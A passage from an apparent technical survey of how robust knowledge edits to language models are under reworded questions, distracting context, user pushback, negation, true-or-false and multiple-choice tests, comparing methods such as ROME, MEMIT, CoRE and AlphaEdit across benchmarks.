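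Success rates on paraphrases are lower when the model writes its answer than when the test compares probabilities. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) made single CounterFact edits to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 and counted a success if the new object appeared in the first sentence of the output. On CounterFact's own paraphrases, ROME scored 74.7 percent and MEMIT 78.2 percent. Meng and colleagues had measured 96.4 and 99.1 percent for ROME by comparing probabilities on two older models.

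The facts in CounterFact are also easier to overwrite than most facts people ask about, because the model often barely knows them. Ma and colleagues found that editing benchmarks contain many subjects whose Wikipedia pages get 100 to 1,000 views a month, while general question-answering datasets contain more subjects with 10,000 to 100,000. The unedited Llama-2 completed only 31.8 percent of the CounterFact prompts with the true object, or 57.0 percent when it was first given examples of the expected answers. For the most viewed subjects, scores on paraphrases were about 14 points below average with ROME and 11 with MEMIT, although efficacy stayed high.

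### Passages and dialogue before the question

Ma and colleagues then put longer texts in front of the question. One of their edits changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. They placed about 300 words from the dictionary's Wikipedia article, with the old answer removed, before the prompt "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". A noisier version began with an article about a Philippine president. Two other versions used a simulated chat about the dictionary, and in one of these a conversation about booking a hotel interrupted the chat.

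They also varied the question. A fill-in-the-blank version put the missing word in the middle of a longer sentence, and a pronoun version read "The language of it is". The table gives the percentage of Llama-2's answers that contained the new object.

| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt used for the edit | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Fill in the blank | 66.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
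| Article, then the edit prompt | 55.7 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 93.2 |
| Article, then the pronoun version | 21.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| Chat with hotel booking, then the edit prompt | 58.1 | 80.5 | 48.8 | 93.4 |
| Chat with hotel booking, then the pronoun version | 24.9 | 41.9 | 6.6 | 88.1 |

When the article came first, the ROME-edited model gave the old object 26.3 percent of the time. The article no longer contained that word, so the model must have recalled it. Ma and colleagues conclude that an edit suppresses the old answer but doesn't erase it. The ROME formula suggests how the article could bring it back. The article mentions the University of Tehran Press, and the key at "Tehran" is probably so different from the dictionary's that the edit doesn't affect what the model stores there, which can still point to Persian.

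The pronoun version lowers the scores further because the question no longer names the subject. The edit then takes effect at an earlier mention of the name, and the model has to carry that information from there to the end of the prompt. SERAC instead fails because its classifier doesn't recognize the blank or pronoun version as a question about a stored edit, so the original model answers.

Edits that install true facts also become less reliable when the prompt changes. When Ma and colleagues edited GPT-J with real changes from MQuAKE-T, ROME scored 100 percent on the edit prompt, 84.4 percent when an article preceded the prompt and 37.0 percent on the fill-in-the-blank version.

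Some simple repairs help. When Ma and colleagues added longer passages and dialogues to the short random texts that ROME uses to compute an edit, the score with an article rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent. The pronoun score rose from 21.0 to 36.8 percent when the edited model first replaced the pronoun with the subject's name.

FT-M, a version of single-layer fine-tuning that uses the ordinary training loss on the new answer, did much better without any repair. It scored 90.6 percent with the article and 85.7 percent with the article and a pronoun. But an edit that also changed unrelated answers could pass these tests, so FT-M's lead means little without a specificity score, which the study doesn't report.

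### Why a new name misses the edit

Another way to reword a question is to call the subject something else. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, give the example of an edit that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica but fails when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia". They tested locate-then-edit methods on CounterFact with three kinds of change:

- **New name.** GPT-4o mini supplied ten other names for each subject.
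- **Shuffled tokens.** The pieces of the name appear in a different order, such as "ia Sloven".
- **Long context.** An unrelated Wikipedia passage of 512 tokens comes before the prompt.

On Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, nearly every ROME and MEMIT edit succeeded on its original prompt. After ROME edits, the new object was the model's top prediction for 62.6 percent of prompts with new names, 13.7 percent of those with shuffled names and 89.8 percent of those with long context. The corresponding figures for MEMIT were 73.4, 32.0 and 94.3 percent.

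To explain the failures, Yan and colleagues measured a(k), the share of the edit's push that each changed prompt receives. New names and shuffled tokens generally reduced it to below 0.4, in some cases to the level of random keys. With long context, it was between 0.2 and 0.9.

How low the factor can go before the edit fails depends on the strength of the old fact. Let g be the lead of the old object over the new one in the unedited model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Let m be the shift toward the new object that the full push produces. If later layers pass the push on in proportion, the edit succeeds under another name when

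a · m > g

An unrelated subject, with its own factor a′ and lead g′, keeps its right answer when

a′ · m < g′

This simplifies two bounds that Yan and colleagues derive by assuming that the edited layer affects the output through a single attention layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Europe" leads "Antarctica" by 3 and the full push shifts the balance by 8. With the name "Slovenia", "Antarctica" then leads by 5. If "Republic of Slovenia" has a factor of 0.3, the shift is only 2.4, and the model still outputs "Europe".

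A push of more than 10 would be enough to change the answer for the longer name. But if Croatia has a factor of 0.35 and the same lead of 3, the model still places it in Europe with a push of 8 (a shift of 2.8) and places it in Antarctica with a push of 10 (a shift of 3.5). When an unrelated subject has a higher factor than an alias and the leads are equal, no push can change the answer for the alias without also changing it for the unrelated subject.

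Yan and colleagues looked for such collisions in about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text. For example, the key for Michael Jordan was close to the key at "Kobe" in a sentence about career assists. But their scores for these pairs are not on the same scale as the factors for new names, so they don't show how often an unrelated subject gets a larger share of the push than an alias does.

ROME still succeeded on more than 60 percent of new names, even though their factors were mostly below 0.4, so the push must often be large enough to work at partial strength. This fits the very high probability that ROME gives the new object. It also means that the excess force that causes many side effects helps an edit keep working when the question is reworded.

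Key mismatch doesn't explain every failed paraphrase. In the same experiments, ROME scored 63.8 percent on ordinary paraphrases, about the same as on new names, even though a paraphrase usually keeps the subject's name and therefore a similar key. ROME searches for v* using one wording of the relation, and the same vector may be less effective at producing the new fact when the wording changes. If so, a better key would not help.

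### Realigning the keys

The remedy that Yan and colleagues propose, REP (Robust Edit Pathway), raises the factor for other names without enlarging the push. It adds a small trainable module between the two matrices of the edited feed-forward module. For each token, a gate decides whether to change the key, and a projection then moves it toward k*:

k̂ = k + gate(k) · projection(k)

One training term brings the keys of the subject's other names closer to k*, and a second keeps k* in place. Neither term involves unrelated subjects, so the gate has to protect them.

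The paper's headline gain of 66.4 points came from EMMET, which extends ROME's hard constraint to batches of facts, on shuffled names that the module had seen in training. On unseen shuffles, the gain was 26 points. The shuffle test is also the least relevant to users, since "ia Sloven" isn't a name for anything and a model shouldn't be expected to treat it as Slovenia. The table therefore shows results for new names that the module had not seen, along with specificity, both in percent before and after adding REP.

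| Model and method | New names, before | New names, after | Specificity, before | Specificity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ROME | 62.6 | 75.5 | 96.1 | 94.6 |
| MEMIT | 73.4 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| EMMET | 60.9 | 82.9 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Mistral, ROME | 71.8 | 84.8 | 94.1 | 92.8 |
| MEMIT | 82.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 85.5 |
| EMMET | 73.5 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2, ROME | 62.7 | 75.6 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
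| MEMIT | 74.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 81.8 |
| EMMET | 70.5 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 76.4 |

The gains on new names are substantial for every model. The paper's summary reports a loss of specificity of less than 1.6 points, which holds for Llama-2 but not for Qwen2, where EMMET loses 16 points. A stricter threshold for the gate preserves more specificity but makes the edit less robust. REP did little for ordinary paraphrases, raising ROME's score on Llama-2 from 63.8 to 66.9, which would be expected if edits fail on paraphrases mostly for another reason. All of these results are for single edits.

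### Words that recall the old answer

In these tests, unrelated text before a prompt did less harm than an article about the subject. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, by Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), introduces a benchmark based on that difference. CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) combines 21,782 records from CounterFact with entities that Wikidata links to the subject, the old object or the new object. GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence containing each entity.

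One edit changes Michael Jordan from a basketball player to a soccer player. A prefix linked to the old object, basketball, is "FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play among teams worldwide." FIBA is basketball's governing body, but the sentence mentions neither Jordan nor basketball. Other prefixes contain the subject or one of the two objects.

The benchmark counts an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new object and leave out the old one. This rule catches failures that a comparison of probabilities would miss. After an edit to the language of Colombia, for instance, a model wrote that people there understand English and then that the official language is Spanish. The rule can also be too strict. Another answer correctly gave an actor's new mother tongue as Dutch but failed because it added that he has a good understanding of French,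 the old object, even though a native Dutch speaker can also know French.

Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. The first five columns of the table show success by type of prefix, and the last shows specificity on CounterFact, all in percent.

| Method | No prefix | Contains old object | Linked to old object | Contains new object | Linked to new object | Specificity |
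|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.1 | 13.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 93.6 | 88.0 | 34.7 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 85.2 | 76.3 | 47.5 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 78.0 | 90.5 | 95.3 | 93.4 | 14.7 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 34.8 |

MEMIT's score drops by 18 points when the prefix is linked to the old object and by 44 when the prefix contains the old object. When the prefix contains the new object, even the unedited model passes 40.1 percent of the time, so high scores in that column are partly due to copying.

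These results come from deliberately difficult prefixes. Park and colleagues preferred rare words closely related to the fact because those distracted the model most. With common words linked to the old object, MEMIT scored 88.0 percent, only about 3 points lower than with no prefix. An average conversation may therefore do less damage than CHED, though one that turns to a closely related subject may do as much.

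The effect also depends on who mentions the word. In a test that checked only the first ten tokens of the answer, MEMIT scored 86.5 percent when a plain-text prefix contained a word linked to the old object, and 73.9 percent when the same sentence came from the user in a chat. Replacing the linked word with a random one raised the chat score to 85.2 percent, so most of the damage in the chat came from the word's connection to the old fact rather than from the extra sentence.

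CoRE (Context Robust Editing), the method that Park and colleagues propose, changes how MEMIT finds the new value. It runs the search with 15 sentences in front of the prompt, built from the subject, the old object and the new object. It also adds a penalty when the model's internal states differ between these prefixes:

penalty = (λ / LD) · Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the states for two prefixes in the same layer, and the sum runs over all pairs of prefixes and all L included layers. D is the number of values in each state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With prefixes linked to the old object, the new sentences alone raise MEMIT's score from 72.7 to 80.1 percent, and adding the penalty raises it to 83.1 percent.

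CoRE's specificity is the same as MEMIT's, and its average on five tests of general ability is slightly higher (47.6 against 47.1), so its added robustness comes with no visible loss on these measures relative to MEMIT. Both methods are 13 points below the unedited model on specificity. EMMET resists distracting prefixes better than CoRE, but its average on the general tests is 7.4, compared with 49.9 before editing, so its robustness is of little use. The specificity prompts in this comparison lack CHED's prefixes, so they can't test whether CoRE makes the new object more likely to appear in the answer to an unrelated question later in the same conversation, the failure that CounterFact+ was designed to find.

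IKE and MEND succeeded on at most 1 percent of edits in this setup. IKE scored near-perfectly in the study by Ma and colleagues, but that study tested one edit at a time and judged success by a more lenient rule, so the two results don't measure the same thing.

### A user who disagrees

Ma and colleagues also tested how an edited model responds when a user questions the new fact. They used two prompts, both of which begin with the edited answer, such as "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is Russian." In the first, the user objects with "No, It can't be, This contradicts my understanding" and asks for the correct answer. In the second, the user proposes the old answer, Persian, and the prompt includes a scripted reply from the model, "Yes! you are right. I apologize for any confusion," before the model generates its own answer.

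On Llama-2, the new object appeared in 24.2 percent of answers with MEMIT, 16.9 percent with ROME, 9.0 percent with SERAC and 1.3 percent with IKE. These numbers are hard to interpret because the second prompt shows the model already conceding, so it would be inconsistent for the model to go back to "Russian". With IKE, the model gave the old answer 49.3 percent of the time. If that figure averages the two prompts, it is about what a model would score if it always gave the old answer after the scripted concession and never gave it after the plain objection.

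An edited model can often still recall the edited fact when a user expresses doubt. Ma and colleagues had the ROME-edited model first write out which fact the prompt was asking for, and then answer. This raised its score under expressed doubt from 16.9 to 75.5 percent, but lowered its score on fill-in-the-blank questions from 67.0 to 41.7 percent. One of the worked examples for this step rewrites a user's objection as just the question, so the method partly teaches the model to disregard the objection.

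An edited model can also back away from a new answer without an explicit challenge. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user in conversations of up to five turns with Llama-2 after 50 successful MEMIT edits. GPT-4 asked about related matters and then returned to the edited fact. In one case, an edit had made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*, and the conversation touched on his work as a biologist. Llama-2 went back to the old answer in 38 percent of the conversations and withdrew the new one without settling on either in another 22 percent. Human annotators found invented statements in 78 percent of the conversations, including a claim that nuclear power plants influenced Southern hip hop. The unedited model also makes things up, but it wasn't tested in the same conversations, so we can't tell how much the edits contributed to the 78 percent.

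*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), presents HalluEditBench, a later benchmark that applies pressure for longer. Its edits replace a model's wrong answers with true ones. The benchmark uses about 2,000 questions for each of Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), sampled from those the model had answered wrongly, so each model's efficacy before editing was zero.

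One edit corrects a model's answer about the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. Huang and colleagues challenge the edited model by telling it "Your answer to the original question is wrong." They then ask whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point and request "Yes" or "No". The right answer is "Yes". They repeat the challenge for ten turns and measure the share of "Yes" answers at each turn.

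The outcome depended heavily on the model. On Llama-2, the scores of all seven methods tested fell sharply over successive turns. On Llama-3 and Mistral, ROME and MEMIT kept nearly the same, fairly high score throughout. Most of Ma and colleagues' results on expressed doubt come from Llama-2, so they may reflect that model's tendency to agree with users, known as sycophancy, as much as any weakness of the edits.

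In-context editing and GRACE had the highest efficacy in HalluEditBench but did poorly when the user challenged the answer. The in-context method is a single sentence stating the new fact, as in RippleEdits. Having the fact in the prompt helps with related questions, but the user's objection is in the prompt too, and the weights still favor the old answer. GRACE probably fails because a challenge is worded so differently from the original question that the stored edit may never take effect. The model would then answer as if unedited, without the user having persuaded it of anything.

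LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, also did badly, so this weakness is not limited to methods that keep the original weights. A yes-or-no challenge that names the new object is a fairly easy test, because a model that tends to answer "Yes" will pass without recalling the fact.

### When giving way is reasonable

Whether a model should keep an edited answer when a user objects depends on who is right and what evidence the user gives. In HalluEditBench, the edit is true and the user gives no evidence, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. In CounterFact, the edit is false, so the user is right to object, and a model that returns to "Persian" gives a true answer even though the researcher records a failed edit. The counterfactual test still fairly measures how firmly the edit holds, but a failed edit doesn't show that the model behaved badly.

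Even when an edit is true, a user who cites a more recent appointment or election may know something the edit doesn't include, and a good model would take that evidence seriously. Neither study includes such a user. Both give higher scores to models that keep their answers, so a model that ignored every correction would score best.

The purpose of the edit also matters. Ma and colleagues point out that a return to the old answer can expose confidential information. If someone edited a model to keep it from revealing a private address, the edit has failed if the model reveals the address under pressure, even if the address is correct.

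For ordinary facts, a fairer standard is how reliably the model keeps to what it learned in training when challenged. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the unedited Llama-2 still names the true author of *Misery* after a challenge. A full test would raise the same objections to many unedited facts that the model states with similar confidence, and would fault the edit only for how much more often the model abandons the edited fact. It would also challenge wrong answers, to check that the model can still be corrected.

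## Negated and true-or-false questions

Tests with reworded questions count an answer as right if the model gives the new object, so a model that named that object whenever the subject came up would pass them all. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore added questions for which the new object is the wrong answer, and others that call for "true" or "false", in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025). They concluded that most of the reported success of editing is an illusion.

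### Four pairings of edit and question

Liu and colleagues wrote each edit and each question in a positive and a negated form, then tested every combination. For the edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English, the pairings are:

| Name | Sentence used for the edit | Question | Is "English" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" | "… is" | Yes |
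| PN | "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" | "… is not" | No |
| NN | "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" | "… is not" | Yes |
| NP | "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" | "… is" | No |

Each score is the share of questions to which the model answers "English". The scores for PP and NN should be high, and those for PN and NP low. Rectified efficacy subtracts a low-is-good score from a high-is-good one, and the average over the four possible differences is

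rectified efficacy = (PP + NN) / 2 − (PN + NP) / 2

A model that always answers "English" scores 0, as does one that never does.

They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. An answer counted as correct only if every token matched. The table gives MEMIT's results in percent. The last column is recalculated from the four scores because a few of the published averages don't match them. Wiki-Counterfact is another set of counterfactual edits.

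| Model and dataset | PP | PN | NN | NP | Rectified efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 22.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 9.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 50.7 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 | 15.9 |
| zsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 5.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 23.7 |
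| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 11.7 |

On CounterFact, Llama-3 answered 69.4 percent of the negated questions with the new object, which is the wrong answer. The sentence "Darrieux's mother language is not English" is compatible with the model's existing knowledge, yet editing such sentences into the model made it give the excluded object 81.5 percent of the time (NP column).

### The shortcut explanation

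According to Liu and colleagues, the edit ties the subject to the new object and largely bypasses the words between them. The search for the new value rewards the model for producing "English" and includes no case where it should not. They compare this to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, where a small, meaningless change to the pixels of a panda photograph makes the classifier output "gibbon". An edit makes a small change to the weights instead of the input, and they see nothing in the method to prevent the same kind of shortcut.

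Part of this is unavoidable with the ROME formula. "Not" comes after the name, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same in both questions, and the edit applies at full strength in both. Only the later tokens and layers can make the answers differ. The same reasoning explains the NP scores. The search looks for a value at "Darrieux" that makes "English" likely after "is not", and if the model treats "is" and "is not" much alike, that value also makes "English" likely after "is".

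However, whatever an unedited model retrieves at "Darrieux" is also fixed before it reads "not". The negated scores would be evidence against editing only if they were worse than the scores for facts the model learned in training. Liu and colleagues give no results for an unedited model on the negated questions in the main text or the appendix.

### How unedited models handle "not"

Language models had trouble with negation before anyone edited them. In *What BERT is not* (2019), Allyson Ettinger tested whether the word "not" affects a model's predictions, using pairs such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". In *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021), Hosseini, Reddy and colleagues found that BERT, a 2018 language model, seemed to ignore negation and predict mostly from the subject of the query, which is the same pattern that Liu and colleagues attribute to editing.

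Newer models still often repeat their answer when a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight unedited models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem is not confined to small or old models.

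Their main measure, the share of correct answers that change under negation, is close to PP − PN for facts a model already knows. This allows a rough comparison with MEMIT's edits:

| Facts | Answers that change under negation, or PP − PN |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, unedited, PopQA | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1, unedited, RippleEdits | 13.5 |
| Llama-3, MEMIT edits, CounterFact | 28.8 |
| Llama-3, MEMIT edits, zsRE | 8.5 |
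| Llama-3, MEMIT edits, MQuAKE | 36.7 |
| Llama-3, MEMIT edits, Wiki-Counterfact | 71.3 |

PopQA is a set of questions about facts of varying popularity. The two studies used different questions and slightly different versions of Llama, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the edited facts don't look unusual. On three of the four datasets, they respond to "not" more than the unedited model's facts from RippleEdits do, by 15 points or more. Only the zsRE edits fall below both unedited figures, by just 5 points.

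There is also reason to expect edited facts to do somewhat worse even without a special shortcut. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often the more confident they had been in it, and edits such as ROME's make a model unusually confident in the new object.

Their analysis of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 suggests how confidence interferes. Negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer, while other components promote the right type of answer, such as a city, and a favored alternative within that type. The model doesn't use the original answer to work out what to exclude. In one head, negation cut attention to the words that carry the answer, such as "Spain", from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it repeated the original answer.

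A calculation with invented numbers shows why a model could repeat a strongly edited fact even when the question is negated. Suppose negation cuts what the model retrieves from the subject to a quarter of its strength and gives an alternative answer a lead of 3. An ordinary fact with a strength of 8 drops to 2, which is too weak to overcome that lead, so the model switches to the alternative. An edited fact with a strength of 16 drops only to 4, so the model repeats it. Negation works the same way on both facts, and the edit fails only because it is stronger.

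The unedited model might also answer "English" to some of the negated questions. Yoon and colleagues found that models tend to repeat one answer under negation, and for questions about someone's native language, that answer could plausibly be a common language. A proper control would therefore measure how often the unedited model gives the new object when asked the negated question, and how often it repeats its own answers when asked comparable questions about facts it knows.

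Training can reduce the problem without changing the facts. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to shift its preference further under negation when it was more confident in its first answer. The share of answers that changed rose from 58.1 to 96.6 percent on PopQA, the training domain, and from 46.9 to 85.0 percent on five other datasets. Editing a model trained this way would separate the two explanations. If the model then handles "not" as well for edited facts as for ordinary ones, the weakness was in its handling of negation; otherwise, the shortcut explanation gains support.

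Using edits to teach a model about negation has had little success. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, installed 1,000 negated facts in Llama-3 with AlphaEdit, but the model became only slightly better at judging negated statements. They left out ROME and MEMIT because those methods badly damaged its judgment of positive statements.

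### The exception of Wiki-Counterfact

On Wiki-Counterfact, the nine methods that Liu and colleagues tested on Llama-3 gave the new object on only 4.2 to 8.2 percent of negated questions. This contradicts their claim that all nine methods "collapse entirely" under negation on all four datasets. They also describe the scores for wrong answers on Wiki-Counterfact as usually higher than on the other datasets, but in their table these scores are the lowest.

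With MEMIT, the rate fell from 77.5 percent on positive questions to 6.2 percent on negated ones. If the answers in this dataset are harder to match exactly, that might explain part of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The word "not" clearly affected the edited model's output, which contradicts the strict form of the shortcut explanation.

Liu and colleagues also used a looser score, which checked only whether the new object was more probable than the old one. On this score, MEMIT's negated rate on Wiki-Counterfact was 80.3 percent. The model usually gave a third answer, but it still ranked the new object above the old one, even though it is now correct to deny the old one. This fits the mechanism in Gemma 3, where negation suppresses an answer and promotes an alternative without working out which answers are excluded. The ranking is a failure of logic, but this result doesn't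 show that the edit caused it.

The attention study by Wang, Tang and colleagues gives better evidence that edits tie a subject too closely to an object. Edited models favored the new object even on prompts about the subject's other properties. That study did include the unedited model, so the edit was clearly responsible.

### Judging the edited statement

The true-or-false test includes the new object in the question. The prompt tells the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply "True" or "False" to a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." After a successful edit, the model should reply "True". The table gives the percentage of statements to which the edited models replied "True".

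| Dataset | Llama-3, MEMIT | Llama-3, AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5, MEMIT | Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 64.6 | 76.5 | 37.3 | 31.2 |
| zsRE | 64.4 | 70.9 | 48.8 | 47.3 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 60.9 | 65.8 | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| MQuAKE | 32.8 | 33.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |

On Qwen2.5, MEMIT had an efficacy of 93.4 percent on CounterFact, but the model labeled only 37.3 percent of the edited statements true. No other method did better on that dataset. On Llama-3, most edits passed on three of the four datasets, so the outcome depends heavily on the model.

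Liu and colleagues consider the two tasks about equally difficult and take the drop as further evidence of shortcuts, but it could have other causes. The instructions to the fact-checker come before the subject's name, which changes the name's key and can weaken the edit's push, as other long contexts do. The edit also pushes toward the word "English", while the right answer here is "True". The model has to retrieve the new fact, compare it with the statement and report the result, and the edit doesn't train the last two steps.

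An unedited model doesn't carry out those steps reliably either. Seo and colleagues had the same version of Llama-3 judge whether answers to questions were hallucinated, with relevant background text in the prompt. It was right 76.5 percent of the time, but when they added "not" to the answers and reversed the labels, this fell to 55.3 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. MEMIT's 64.6 percent on CounterFact looks like a moderate loss compared with the 76.5 percent for positive statements. Qwen2.5's scores are harder to explain this way, and for that model the test suggests that many edits are shallow. Asking Qwen2.5 about facts it can already complete, such as whether Darrieux's mother tongue is French, would be a direct control.

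The scoring lowers the results a little. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model accepted both before and after the edit, but counted as failures those that it accepted before and rejected afterwards. Suppose an unedited model accepts 200 of 1,000 statements, and the edited model accepts 150 of those and 400 of the other 800. The edit has changed half of the verdicts that needed changing, but the score is 400 out of 850, or 47 percent.

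A model could also pass by becoming more likely to answer "True" to any statement. This may have happened with EMMET on Qwen2.5 and MQuAKE, where efficacy was only 38.2 percent but the model accepted 74.1 percent of the edited statements, while no other method exceeded 17 percent. Testing statements that name a third language, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is German", would expose a general bias toward agreement.

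On CounterFact with Llama-3, methods that do better on the negation test tend to do worse on the true-or-false test. MEMIT-LTI, a variant of MEMIT, has the highest average rectified efficacy (26.1) but the second-lowest acceptance rate (54.4 percent). PMET has the lowest rectified efficacy (15.8) but the second-highest acceptance rate (69.1 percent). If a single shortcut caused both kinds of failure, methods that do well on one test should do well on the other. Differences in edit strength would explain the results better, since a stronger edit is harder for "not" to suppress and also makes the edited statement seem more certain. EMMET doesn't fit this explanation, because it does badly on both tests.

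### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

A multiple-choice test avoids both negation and the words "true" and "false". In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the edited model a question from zsRE with two options: its answer before the edit and the new answer. A second version adds the option "uncertain". They call it "surface compliance" when the model writes the new answer in response to the question but doesn't select it from the options.

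Their main results are for 1,000 edits to Llama-3. Besides AlphaEdit, they tested RLEdit, which trains an editor by reinforcement learning, and UltraEdit, which needs neither a trained editor nor a marked subject. The log margin in the table is the average of log P(new answer) − log P(old answer) after the edit. The other columns are percentages.

| Method | Efficacy, teacher forcing | Efficacy, own output | Selects the new answer | Log margin |
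|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 | |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 14.40 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 | 8.17 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 | 2.95 |

RLEdit shows the effect most clearly. A margin of 8.17 in natural logarithms means that the new answer is typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one when the model answers freely. Yet the model selected the new answer from the options in only 41.9 percent of cases. A large shift in probability on one prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the new answer when both are offered.

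Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit fell below the unedited model, but in these figures they are 8 and 4 points above it. Neither gap is large for a test this sensitive to format. In a separate check, the unedited model's average share of new answers ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on the order of the options and whether they included "uncertain".

AlphaEdit, by contrast, largely passes. The model selected the new answer about as often as it wrote it. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortcut to locating the one token that best steers the output, usually the end of the subject's name. AlphaEdit does this, while RLEdit and UltraEdit, the methods that fail, are not locate-then-edit methods. The study therefore supports the general warning that a model can produce an answer without consistently preferring it, but not the claim that locate-then-edit methods cause the problem.

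The unedited model also serves as a control, which the negation test lacks. It chose the annotated answer over its own in a third of cases, even though Gu and colleagues had kept only questions on which it repeated its original answer after reading passages it had written to support that answer. Some of those switches may be sensible, since the annotated answers are meant to be true and a model may recognize a right answer that it couldn't recall. Still, knowledge from training can also look like surface compliance, and the model edited with AlphaEdit kept its edited answers more often than the unedited model kept its original ones.

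AlphaEdit's edits usually failed when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer. The edited model then selected the new answer only 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.0 percent for the unedited model. An irrelevant passage lowered the edited model's score only from 79.4 to 69.4 percent. The prompt asks the model to use the information provided, and the unedited model selected the new answer 88.5 percent of the time when a passage supported it. Most of the drop therefore reflects ordinary reliance on the prompt. However, the edited model scored lower than the unedited one when the passage supported the old answer, which suggests that the edit made the model somewhat more sensitive to reminders of the old fact.

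Gu and colleagues also edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first to the true answer, then to a false one, then back to the true one. With AlphaEdit, the model selected the intended answer in 79.4 percent of cases after the first round, 56.6 percent after the second and 56.8 percent after the third. They conclude that conflicting edits leave residues that make later changes less reliable. But by the end of the third round the model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and AlphaEdit's performance on general tests also declined as edits accumulated. Making 2,000 edits to other facts before installing the true answers would separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of the number of edits.

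## Free-form answers and long runs of edits

In the multiple-choice study by Gu, Huang and colleagues, AlphaEdit's efficacy was lower when the model wrote its own answers than under teacher forcing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much of editing's reported success depends on such scoring choices. They also made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, and with most methods the model lost nearly all the new facts. Other studies tested whether a model can still do arithmetic, answer general questions or refuse harmful requests after so many edits.

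Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a test set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. Each edit corrects a wrong answer the model had given, which is closer to the practical purpose of editing than installing a false fact.

### One answer, two scores

One QAEdit question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", and the edit installs the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". In this example, the edited model writes the name and then keeps repeating it. The table shows that answer scored in two ways.

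| | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone, as in the edit | "Please answer the question:" followed by the question |
| Before each new token | The tester supplies the correct earlier tokens | The model continues from its own earlier tokens |
| End of the answer | After as many tokens as the correct answer has | At a period, a line break or the model's end-of-text marker |
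| Comparison | Share of tokens that match | GPT-4o mini judges the whole answer |
| Text scored | "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" | "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen …" |
| Result | 100 percent | Wrong |

The usual method ignores everything after the first copy of the name. The realistic method counts the answer as wrong because GPT-4o mini is instructed to reject repeated answers.

Teacher forcing hides a different kind of error because it gives partial credit for an answer the model would not have written on its own, as in the earlier "New York City" example.

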